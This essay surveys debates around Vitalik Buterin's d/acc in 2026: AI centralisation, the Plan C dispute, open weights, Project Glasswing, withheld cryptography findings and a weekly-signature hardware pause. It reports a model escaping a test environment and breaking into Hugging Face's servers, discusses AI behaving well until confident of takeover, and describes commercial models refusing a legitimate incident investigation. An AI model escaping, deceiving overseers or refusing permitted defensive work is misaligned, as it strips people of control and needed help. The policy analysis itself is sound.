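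Bostrom's argument depends on there being a black ball that people can't build defenses against. If there isn't one, humanity would have taken on the danger of total surveillance for nothing. But if somebody does find an easy way to destroy cities, none of Buterin's objections would make surveillance unnecessary. The most sensible course is probably to start with narrow controls on known dangers, such as checks on orders for pathogen DNA. These might fail against a black ball that nobody foresaw, and Bostrom would consider that too great a risk.

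### One project for the world

Other proposals would centralize only AI. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), whose member states would prohibit advanced AI development everywhere else. The consortium would work in a secure facility and share the benefits among its members. Because it would have no close rivals, its researchers could spend months on safety testing without a competitor passing them, and could stop if they found something alarming.

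Buterin's worry that such a body would become a minimal world government also applies to a "pivotal act," in which somebody builds an AI to perform one action that makes the world permanently safer, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Whoever performed it would be deciding for all of humanity, and nobody could vote to reverse the decision.

The early history of nuclear weapons suggests that an arrangement like MAGIC would also be hard to set up. In 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities and that the United States give up its bombs once the system was working. Neither side trusted the other to control the transition, and the Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to stop its own program while the Americans still had their bombs.

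Governments later settled for an agency that inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own them. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but even now only nine do. Alliances and the cost of the weapons are part of the reason. The inspectors have also missed things, including much of Iraq's secret program before 1991. Still, they have helped restrain a dangerous technology without becoming a world government. An inspectorate for AI would need much less trust than MAGIC, because a corrupt inspectorate could overlook a violation or harass an honest company but would have no superintelligence of its own.

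### Would many AIs stay in balance?

Opponents of a single AI project often suggest having many people and companies develop AI instead, so that no one system becomes dominant. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI." He finds the idea interesting but doubts the balance would last, based on his experience trying to maintain a similar one in Ethereum.

Ethereum's computers can run any of several programs, called clients, written by different teams. This protects the network because a bug in one client is unlikely to appear in the others. The computers vote on each batch of transactions, with votes weighted by money deposited, and a batch becomes final when two-thirds of the vote supports it. If a client with more than a third of the vote stops working, no batch can become final until its users recover. If a client with more than two-thirds has a bug, the network could finalize the resulting error.

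The share of one Ethereum client, Prysm, fell from more than 70 percent to below 45 percent by November 2023. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin attributes this to deliberate effort and social pressure, not to an automatic market process. He notes that many markets have turned out to be natural monopolies, in which one supplier tends to become dominant. In December 2025, a fault in Prysm caused about a quarter of the network's votes to go missing, but the network kept finalizing transactions because Prysm's share was by then well under a third.

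AI would be harder to keep in balance than Ethereum. Everyone who deposits money in Ethereum loses if the network fails, so even Prysm's users had a reason to want fewer people to use it, but an AI company usually gains when its rivals shrink. Buterin also told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how AI improves. A 10 percent lead stays at 10 percent if both AIs double in capability every six months, but it grows if AIs improve faster as they become more capable.

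A modest lead could become decisive if each AI's growth rate is proportional to its capability. If the weaker AI starts out growing at 100 percent a year and the stronger one starts 10 percent ahead in capability, the leader is 83 percent ahead after 0.8 years and eleven times as capable after 0.9 years. The formula reaches infinity soon afterward, so it is only an illustration. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an improvement that multiplies computing power by 100. The first AI to find it could use it to find the remaining improvements before anyone else did.

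Rivals can reduce a lead by hiring the leader's staff, copying published ideas or training on the leader's outputs. A balance of power might therefore last as long as progress depends on knowledge that spreads easily. But Buterin sees no outside force that could restore a lost balance once AIs are more capable than people. He adds that even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs might leave humans as their pets. So although he argues against a single controller, he doesn't trust unregulated competition either.

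### The dispute over Plan C

In autumn 2026, this question divided people who agree that AI could be catastrophic. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom Buterin has admired since his teens, sorted plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups in *Against SURA* (2026). Plan A is a global pause, preferably lasting decades, during which scientists could work on alignment or on making people more intelligent.

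Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause. Companies that take alignment seriously, which he calls "alignment-pilled," try to stay ahead of those that don't. When their AI is about to become superintelligent, they stop together and use whatever lead they have for alignment research. The lead might be six months for one company, or two months for two companies acting together. They then release what they hope is a safe superintelligence just before a less careful company can release its own. Stopping so late is dangerous, but it lets them use very advanced AI in the research.

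Alexander prefers Plan A. He argues against a position he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness." As he describes it, SURA requires careful companies to stop even if their rivals continue, employees to resign even if they work on alignment, and worried countries to restrict AI even if others don't. He says most of the AI safety community expected to need something like Plan C until about 2023, when the public reaction to ChatGPT made a global pause look more achievable. He thinks the community has since overcorrected and might give up Plan C while making a pause little or no more likely.

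Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He compares Plan C with the cruder view of some American technologists that their country should dominate AI. He finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful, but thinks the two are the same in practice. In both, a group decides that it is good and AI is dangerous, and concludes that it should build powerful AI before anyone worse does.

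Buterin bases his main objection on a distinction Alexander himself drew in the 2010s. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for good and bad people, while asymmetric weapons, such as honest debate, favor whoever is right. Buterin connects this distinction with a moral rule, similar to Kant's, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Plan C fails this test because any company can decide that it is the careful one. If five companies race because each sincerely believes it is the most responsible, at least four are mistaken and have only sped up the race by acting on that belief.

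Buterin believes that AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area used to look for rules that people with different values could accept (a "large-coalition" outlook) and now try to make sure the right people win (a "small-coalition" one). He warns that both sides in a conflict often have good reasons to think they are right. He has only medium confidence in his argument as a whole.

Alexander answered that he also wants agreements among opponents. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. If people can't get such an agreement, he doesn't think they should pressure the better side to surrender. Likewise, he doesn't think Ukraine should lay down its arms because war is evil, or that one country should destroy its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

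*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this answer and offers a different comparison. Drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In this comparison the careful company is another attacker, rather than a defender as in the comparison with Ukraine. Pace's version fits better in one respect, since a Ukrainian soldier, unlike the company, doesn't endanger the whole world by fighting. But his Mexico has a government that can stop both groups, and Alexander proposed Plan C for a world in which nobody has been able to do that.

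Some of the disagreement is about numbers that nobody knows. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving with a global pause, a 50 percent chance if a careful company leads the race, and a 30 percent chance if the careful companies have quit. If the chance of a pause is 10 percent, keeping Plan C open gives an overall chance of survival of 54 percent (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5). Quitting would do as well only if it raised the chance of a pause to 40 percent. But if the chance of survival without a careful leader is 45 percent, raising the chance of a pause to 20 percent would be enough.

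This calculation favors Alexander if careful companies are much safer and their resignation would persuade few people. It also treats every world where humanity survives as equally good, even one in which the winning company's AI makes all the important decisions forever. Buterin's objection is largely about that world, so a higher chance of survival doesn't answer it.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Alexander's post four weeks before Buterin did, for mostly different reasons. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) starts from the position that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He accepts Alexander's point that the world may well have to rely on Plan C, and calls it the strongest in the post, but says it doesn't follow that any particular person should work on Plan C.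 He expects reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out to improve the odds even for Plan C, though he isn't sure. Mowshowitz's main concern is the building of superintelligence, even by a democratic world government, while Buterin's is who gets to decide for everyone else. In a later post, *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AI companies have no good plan for avoiding a future in which their own AIs take charge, and that the least bad alternative is not to build superintelligent AI.

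SURA may also be an unfairly weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and existing products, and resumes training if nobody else joins. It would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers, so Plan C would still be possible. Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do. They would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals were likely to cooperate, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

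The economic argument for Plan C is that safety takes money and time. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, says companies can monitor training more closely, or delay when something looks risky, only if they have a lead and some market power. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and all of them would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views. His argument is a problem for d/acc, which aims to spread power among many competitors, because close competition could leave none of them able to slow down.

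But Plan C also needs a lead, which the careful companies may not have. CA23, a pseudonymous critic, argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is in effect following such a plan and will probably have a lead of less than a month. CA23 grants that the plan is one of the few worked out in detail, and that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy. But a month is very little time to find out whether a superintelligent AI is safe, and the company would be checking its own work with a rival close behind. If it made a mistake, outsiders would probably learn of it only after the release. Buterin wants safeguards that don't rely on one laboratory's lead, including international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

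## Should defensive tools and AI models be open to everyone?

Giving everyone access to defensive tools and AI models is one way to avoid depending on a single laboratory. D/acc seems to require this, because people can't check or repair a defense whose workings are secret, and the supplier may withdraw it. But attackers can use open tools too. A program that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help a gang find them and hold the hospital to ransom.

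### Buterin's case for openness

Buterin made his fullest case for openness in his September 2025 essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. Openness means that outsiders can study a technology's design, copy it and improve it. Verifiability means that the people who depend on the technology can check that it does what its makers promise. A technology can be open without being verifiable. If a government publishes the code of its voting machines, experts can look for mistakes, but a voter still can't tell whether the machine in the polling station runs that code. Buterin uses "full-stack" to mean that people should be able to check every layer, including the chips, because a compromised chip can make even sound software unsafe.

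He would apply this even to security cameras. Anyone could pick a camera in a public place and take it apart to see what it does with its footage, and he suggests university computer science clubs could do this as an exercise. Random checks would make it risky for a city to lie about its cameras, though they wouldn't stop a city that openly decided to track protesters.

Buterin's main example from biology is closed vaccine production. Covid vaccines reached rich countries well before poor ones. He argues that dose-sharing programs could have only a limited effect because the vaccines relied on expensive proprietary processes that few places could carry out. He also thinks officials damaged public trust by talking as if the vaccines had no risks.

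In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it didn't share its manufacturing methods. Afrigen, a South African company working with the World Health Organization, had to reconstruct them from public information and made its first laboratory batches only in early 2022. Permission to copy the vaccine was of little use without the know-how, so open vaccine projects have good reason to publish their methods as well as their designs.

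A vaccine recipe is of very little use to an attacker, but instructions for making a germ more contagious would help one a great deal. It is harder to decide whether to openly share tools and findings that help both attackers and defenders. That decision depends largely on which side can act on them first.

### How long does exposure last?

Suppose somebody publishes a weakness. Attackers need *A* days to exploit it, and defenders need *D* days to fix it. If *D* is larger than *A*, exposure lasts *D* − *A* days. If defenders learn of it *h* days before everyone else, exposure shrinks to *D* − *A* − *h* days, or to nothing if the head start is long enough. The figures in the table are illustrative.

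| | Attackers need | Defenders need | Exposure with no head start | With 30 days' head start | With 180 days' head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 2 days | 10 days | 8 days | None | None |
| Pathogen | 60 days | 300 days | 240 days | 210 days | 60 days |

Eight days of warning would be enough for the software flaw, but defenders would need eight months for the pathogen. Publishing the weakness would therefore be reckless unless they had already built much of the defense. Preparing in advance shortens the time they need. If a vaccine factory kept ready saves 100 days, the period of exposure is 100 days shorter.

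Security researchers have long relied on this reasoning. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives the developer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline is as important as the delay, because without a deadline the developer can put off the repair indefinitely.

In this model, secrecy backfires when an attacker already knows the weakness. It protects nobody, and users who haven't heard about the weakness can't switch off the vulnerable machine. Openness can also shorten *D* by letting more people work on the repair. *D* differs between users, and no head start will help the owners of old PHP servers who never install updates.

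### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it judged too good at hacking for general release. It provided the model through a program called Project Glasswing to selected organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and about 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

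The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The developers repaired both. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in Firefox, its browser, with a single release. But as with PHP, repairs lagged far behind discoveries. When Anthropic announced the program, developers had repaired fewer than 1 percent of all the flaws the model had found.

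Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much the model had improved at finding them in practice.

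Epoch AI's distinction matters for the exposure model because skill at exploiting known flaws mostly reduces the time attackers need. This strengthens the case for withholding the AI model but weakens the claim that its recipients gained an extraordinary tool. Exploitation is also of some use to defenders. PHP's developers, for example, had seen signs of their most troublesome flaw two years before anyone showed them a working attack.

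The head start lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months is more than enough time to fix a flaw that takes ten days, but it would have been slightly too short for the PHP repair, which took ten weeks.

The safeguards also got in the way of legitimate users. Scott Alexander complained that Fable seized up when people asked it about biology, though it later handled these questions a little more gracefully. The makers of closed models have to guess from a few lines of text whether a user is attacking or defending, which is hard because someone studying an attack types many of the same things as an attacker.

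Glasswing was defensive acceleration with very little decentralization. It plausibly made defense easier relative to attack, at least for two months, but one company decided who got the tool, for how long and on what terms. Many of the recipients already had some of the best security teams in the world. A small maker of hospital software had more to gain from access but was much less likely to get it.

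Still, people without access to the model also benefit from it. Once OpenBSD's developers publish a repair, anyone can inspect and install it without dealing with Anthropic. A user who updates Firefox gets the same protection whether a volunteer or a model limited to 50 organizations found the flaw. Supporters of d/acc have more reason to object when people need a supplier's permission every day, as they do with a closed model that monitors their network for intruders.

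Anthropic could have kept the head start while giving up some of the control, for example by publishing its criteria for choosing recipients, letting an outside body hear appeals, and setting the end date in advance. However, a longer list of recipients would have made leaks more likely. Even with the short list, a few people gained access without permission through an outside contractor, Bloomberg reported in April.

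### The July letter

By summer the argument had moved from one company's model to open weights in general. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it. On 24 July, Microsoft led an open letter in support of such models. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 companies signed it, including NVIDIA, Amazon and later OpenAI.

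The signers argue that closed models aren't automatically safe. Intruders can steal or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If most of the world relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. Many independent researchers can examine an open model and build safeguards for it. This is close to Buterin's argument, although open weights provide only part of what he means by verifiability. Anyone can test the model, but they can't tell from its billions of numbers how the developer trained it or whether it contains a hidden weakness.

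The best evidence for the letter's supporters comes from an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *America Should Out-Open China*, from Coin Center, a group that campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrency, describes how OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weights model, on its own computers, so it didn't have to send the stolen passwords to anyone else.

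Coin Center compares restrictions on open models to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption scheme that would have kept a spare key for the government. Criminals would have used other encryption. Similarly, an attacker can use a model without safeguards, while a law-abiding defender is limited to one that refuses some requests. The group adds that American export controls on Anthropic reminded foreign customers that Washington could cut off their access to a closed model.

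Most of the participants also had something to gain. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that open models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that NVIDIA benefits when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Academics need open models for their research, and Artzi acknowledges that he does too. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, does not discuss Google.

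Artzi thinks the debate neglects money. Volunteers can write open-source software, but nobody can train a leading AI model without paying for enormous amounts of hardware and electricity. Some open models may have been trained partly on the outputs of closed ones, a technique called distillation. If so, the companies that make closed models have been partly subsidizing their open competitors, and d/acc would be relying on the concentrated industry it wants to replace.

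### Why biology is different

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days later it published its own position. In it, chief executive Dario Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he called for action against large-scale distillation. The company said it had never asked for a ban on open weights, and it supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

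The strongest argument against the letter comes from biology. Amodei had argued in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. The Hugging Face case doesn't refute this argument, because an engineer with the same AI as the attacker can repair a server within days, but a doctor with the same AI still has to wait for vaccines and treatments to be tested and manufactured.

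A developer also can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. Artzi, who sympathizes with the open side, accepts that safeguards are worth something even if people can defeat them. He compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

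Alexander takes both sides seriously and doesn't want a ban now. He thinks open weights could decide whether people enter the age of AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", because an open model is the only kind a user can truly own. He also expects that open models won't last. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If a dangerous ability appears in the closed models first, their makers have about six months to warn people and prepare before open models catch up.

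In the exposure model, a six-month gap is enough for the software flaw but leaves 60 days of exposure to the pathogen. The gap also may not last. Artzi wrote in late July that new Chinese models seemed to have closed much of it, though he wanted to wait a few weeks for better evidence.

Alexander's case against acting early is mainly political. He thinks the public dislikes paying to prevent a disaster but reacts strongly, sometimes too strongly, after the first small one. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects something similar with biological terrorism. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by a private group or individual on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective,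 and he thinks a government would panic at the first AI-assisted anthrax letter that killed two people.

The main weakness, which Alexander acknowledges, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the warning might never come. Suppose somebody attempts an attack once every two years on average. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the increase takes three years, and the chance of at least one warning attempt is about 78 percent. If each takes one month, the increase takes nine months and the chance falls to 31 percent. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would raise the chance of a warning, and he thinks hacking alone would alarm people enough to serve as one.

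Another weakness, harder to repair, is that a ban on open weights after the first deaths can stop new releases, but the models people have already downloaded will keep working. His plan therefore works only if the first warning comes from a model much weaker than anything already in circulation could become with further training. The median of zero is also little comfort, because a contagious germ would do nearly all its harm in one exceptional attack.

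### Buterin on wider access

Buterin puts more weight on who benefits from AI. In his November 2026 reply to Alexander about Plan C, he says that people who expect AI to be roughly as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want all of humanity to share it. In the nineteenth century, countries outside Europe suffered from having no industry when their opponents did. He doesn't want a few people in one country to decide who gets first-class or second-class access to AI. He sympathizes with open-weights laboratories in China and elsewhere, and has trouble taking seriously the label "distillation attackers" for companies that learn from their rivals' models.

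This is an argument about power, and the evidence about pathogens doesn't refute it. A country that needs an American company's permission to give its doctors and engineers the best tools depends on that company, even if the company always agrees. But Buterin also describes a second group, who expect AI to create security and biological dangers faster than societies can adapt. They have good reason to fear an open model that could help someone make a pathogen. Buterin doesn't claim that open weights are safe in every case.

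Deciding which AI abilities should be open case by case would fit d/acc better than a single rule. An open model that checks software or warns people about scams gives defenders a tool they can own. A developer could leave out or remove detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens before releasing such a model, and few users would miss it. But somebody would have to test whether that knowledge was gone, preferably before release, and proponents of d/acc haven't said who should have the power to stop the release of a model that fails.

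### Findings that nobody will publish

In December 2026 the argument moved from releasing models to publishing discoveries made while testing them. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no software update can remove them. Users have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rely on different mathematical problems and were originally designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

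The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and spies on foreign ones, had told operators of national security systems on 2 December to change over immediately. Eight technology companies supported the call that day, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027.

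Buterin asked the researchers to publish their findings or at least name the affected algorithms. He had a direct interest in the answer because Ethereum accounts rely on elliptic-curve signatures, an older kind of public-key cryptography that post-quantum methods are meant to replace.

The exposure model gives the companies a serious argument against the first request. If changing over takes two years and a well-funded attacker could use the published method within 90 days, immediate publication would leave about 640 days of exposure. But secrecy helps only until somebody else makes the same discovery. The companies warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research, and they argue that early discovery gives defenders time to act. Defenders can use that time much better if they know what to replace first.

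VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling American officials since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused. interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, highlighted its report that the NSA had privately rejected or pulled back some advanced models.

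A pause may have been sensible, but an intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes is an awkward supervisor for it, because the agency may gain from weaknesses that others don't know about. VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Buterin could make the same complaint here that he made about the secrecy of OpenAI's board in 2023, and more is at stake now.

Many cryptographers consider attacks on their own systems essential. Blaze (2026), who in 1994 showed how users could get around the Clipper chip's government access, wrote on 30 November that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers". He was defending Anthropic's attempts to make disruptive discoveries, whether by people or machines. In July, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had argued (quoted in Willison, 2026) that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this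 work, because the world was already choosing and installing replacements. But Green meant a *public* ability to test them, and outsiders can't learn much from an attack they aren't allowed to see.

The same week, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum systems. One described a new attack. Independent cryptographers could read the paper, and a panel concluded that the attack didn't break the American standards. Only a small group can check the withheld findings in the same way, so the public has to trust the companies and two governments when they say there is no immediate danger.

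Rumors filled the gap. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled financial markets. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) says some people were claiming encryption had been "cracked". He says this is untrue as far as he can tell, and that some of the early talk came from misreading a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

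Buterin's second request, to name the algorithms, is therefore much easier to defend than his first. Naming them would have helped attackers somewhat, but the advice to adopt post-quantum methods had already narrowed the search to a few older systems, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves, which any capable attacker was already studying. Defenders would have gained more. Anthropic can order its engineers to replace an algorithm by next summer, but Ethereum's users have to be persuaded, and they will want to know which of their keys are at risk before they agree to an expensive change.

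## Does d/acc have an answer to superintelligent AI?

D/acc depends on defenses that nobody has built yet, such as pocket virus testers and vaccines that any clinic can make, and superintelligent AI may arrive before them. Even replacing vulnerable encryption will take years, though the replacements already exist. In *d/acc*, Buterin recounts the objection that the defenses might take half a century, while human-level AI looks likely within three years and superintelligence three years after that.

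The strength of the objection depends on how long the defenses take to build. If they would take 15 years at today's pace and superintelligence is six years away, doubling the pace would finish them in seven and a half years, still 18 months late. A pause of one to two years could cover most or all of that gap. If they would take 50 years, doubling the pace would leave them 19 years late, and a short pause would make almost no difference.

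Buterin has tended to expect slower progress than his critics do. In July 2025 he noted that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, an AI could do a whole career's work unaided by the mid-2030s. Some skeptics thought even this was too fast, because AI was good at matching patterns and original thought might need methods that nobody had found. That is harder to argue now that AI has gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as Buterin notes in his November 2026 essay. He gives no date for superintelligence and thinks nobody should have more than medium confidence about where AI is going.

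### Repairs that come too late

Buterin takes some of his optimism from environmental history. In *My techno-optimism*, he observes that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it, as long as people deliberately work on the fix. London's Great Smog killed thousands in 1952, for example, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act four years later.

One early critic of the essay replied that in such cases the harm had been visible for years before anyone repaired it. A superintelligent AI that turned on humanity might not leave anybody to build version N+1. Buterin says much the same elsewhere in the essay, explaining that an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, and that people use resources and could threaten it. He and the critic therefore agree that AI may be an exception to the pattern, so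 London's cleaner air gives little reason for confidence about it.

Smaller accidents could still serve as warnings. An AI that clumsily tried to take over a data center might frighten governments into acting, as the smog did. But a more capable AI would have a reason to behave well until it was confident of winning, so the warnings could stop just as the danger became serious.

### Merging with the machines

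Buterin's first answer, in 2023, was that people should merge with AI. He doesn't think they can control superintelligence for long just by giving it orders, as the crew in *Star Trek* do with their ship's computer. He considers that arrangement very unstable because the person giving the orders knows less than the machine and thinks less well. He compares the machine to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old but could probably talk the child into signing a release. Competition makes human control even harder to keep, since a civilization that let its machines decide would outperform one that didn't.

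Buterin doesn't want a kindly AI in charge either. When he asked people which future with superintelligence they would like to live in, they most often chose the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where machines called Minds look after everybody. Life there is comfortable, but he thinks the humans are little more than pets.

He would start with tools that people steer continuously. For example, an artist and an AI might take turns revising a picture, instead of the artist typing one instruction and accepting the result. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, and could shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically and eventually upload their minds to computers, where backups could protect them from physical harm.

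The first step is sensible even if the later ones never happen. An AI that needs a person's approval at each stage has fewer chances to carry out a bad plan. Buterin still held this view in early 2026, when a developer announced an AI that supposedly supported itself financially, improved itself and copied itself without human help. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he warned that giving AI more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase the danger.

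The later steps may not arrive in time. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a brain implant let a woman who had lost her speech to a nerve disease communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. Faster implants might not help healthy people much, because the brain itself is slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, however much their senses take in.

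Uploading is further off. In 2024 scientists finished mapping the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and even a complete map of it would not be a working copy. Powerful AI could greatly speed up this research, but people would then have to trust that AI before they had merged with it.

Merged minds would also have trouble competing. Buterin imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, so it could do 1,000 hours of human work in one hour. If a person still had to do 1 percent of the thinking, the same work would take about 11 hours, ten for the person and one for the machine. An implant that made the person twice as fast would cut this to about six hours, but a rival AI working without a person would still finish in one. Buterin's argument against *Star Trek* therefore applies to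 his own proposal, at least until people can run their minds on computers.

Nielsen thinks the argument about competition needs caveats. Computers play chess far better than people do, yet people still run chess and compete for the world championship. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody can yet exclude computers from an arms race the way organizers can exclude them from a chess tournament.

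Nielsen is more pessimistic than Buterin about merging. He argues that technology gives control to the people who make it, even when it is open source. He could in principle rewrite his browser, but in practice he is stuck with the one he gets. This problem would be much worse with an implant that can read and write thoughts. For that reason, Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work. Experts could then find hidden functions, but most patients still couldn't check their own implants.

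### Making somebody pay

In January 2025 Buterin asked what regulation he would support if superintelligence were five years away. He wanted rules that would still work as the technology changed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety measures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Developers were also starting to spend more on running models and less on training them, and a threshold based on training costs would not count that spending.

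Liability avoids this problem because it depends on the harm done. Imagine that a small biotech company rents an AI agent from a cloud provider, and that the agent breaks into a university laboratory and uses its equipment to make a toxin. The victims might be able to sue four parties:

- The biotech company is the *user*. Buterin likes user liability best because users decide what the AI does, so they would want tools that follow instructions closely.
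- The cloud provider is the *deployer*. It is more likely to have enough money to pay, and it can refuse suspicious requests.
- The *developer* trained the model, and has a lot of influence over how safe it is.
- The university is the *owner of the hijacked equipment*. Buterin considers this form of liability under-explored and especially suited to d/acc, because it would give everyone who runs computers or laboratories a reason to secure them.

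He describes liability for deployers and developers as a "tax" on control. A developer who publishes a model and gives up control over it would be less liable than a company that can still supervise its customers. The company would have to use some of that control, say 20 percent, to prevent harm to the public.

Liability works well for fraud and ordinary hacking, but much less well for catastrophes. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only $10 billion. And after an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophic, which would make companies pay for the risk while courts can still collect.

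Making owners liable might also concentrate power. A large hospital group could afford better security and insurance, while a village clinic might hand its computers over to one of a few big cloud companies to avoid being sued. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere because small innovators need freedom from lawsuits, but he doesn't say where liability should stop. He also admits that liability does little about militaries.

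### Weekly permission to run

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support what he calls a soft pause. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90–99 percent for one to two years, and use it only if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a century of complacency. In his more advanced version, manufacturers would build a tamper-resistant chip into industrial AI hardware, and it would work like this:

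1. Each week, three major international bodies sign a short message that permits AI hardware to run for another week. At least one of the three has no military ties.
2. The chip in each machine gets the message over the internet and checks all three signatures.
3. If any signature is missing, the machine stops.

The message doesn't name particular machines, so the bodies can't authorize one without authorizing all of them. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had been published on a public blockchain. Otherwise, the bodies might announce a pause and secretly give the signatures to a favored army.

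Consumer laptops and phones would keep working, which is one reason Buterin aims for a 90–99 percent cut in computing power instead of a complete stop. He expects the nuisance of getting a weekly signature online to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to these devices. He prefers to regulate hardware because every generation of AI so far has depended heavily on computing power, whatever methods developers used.

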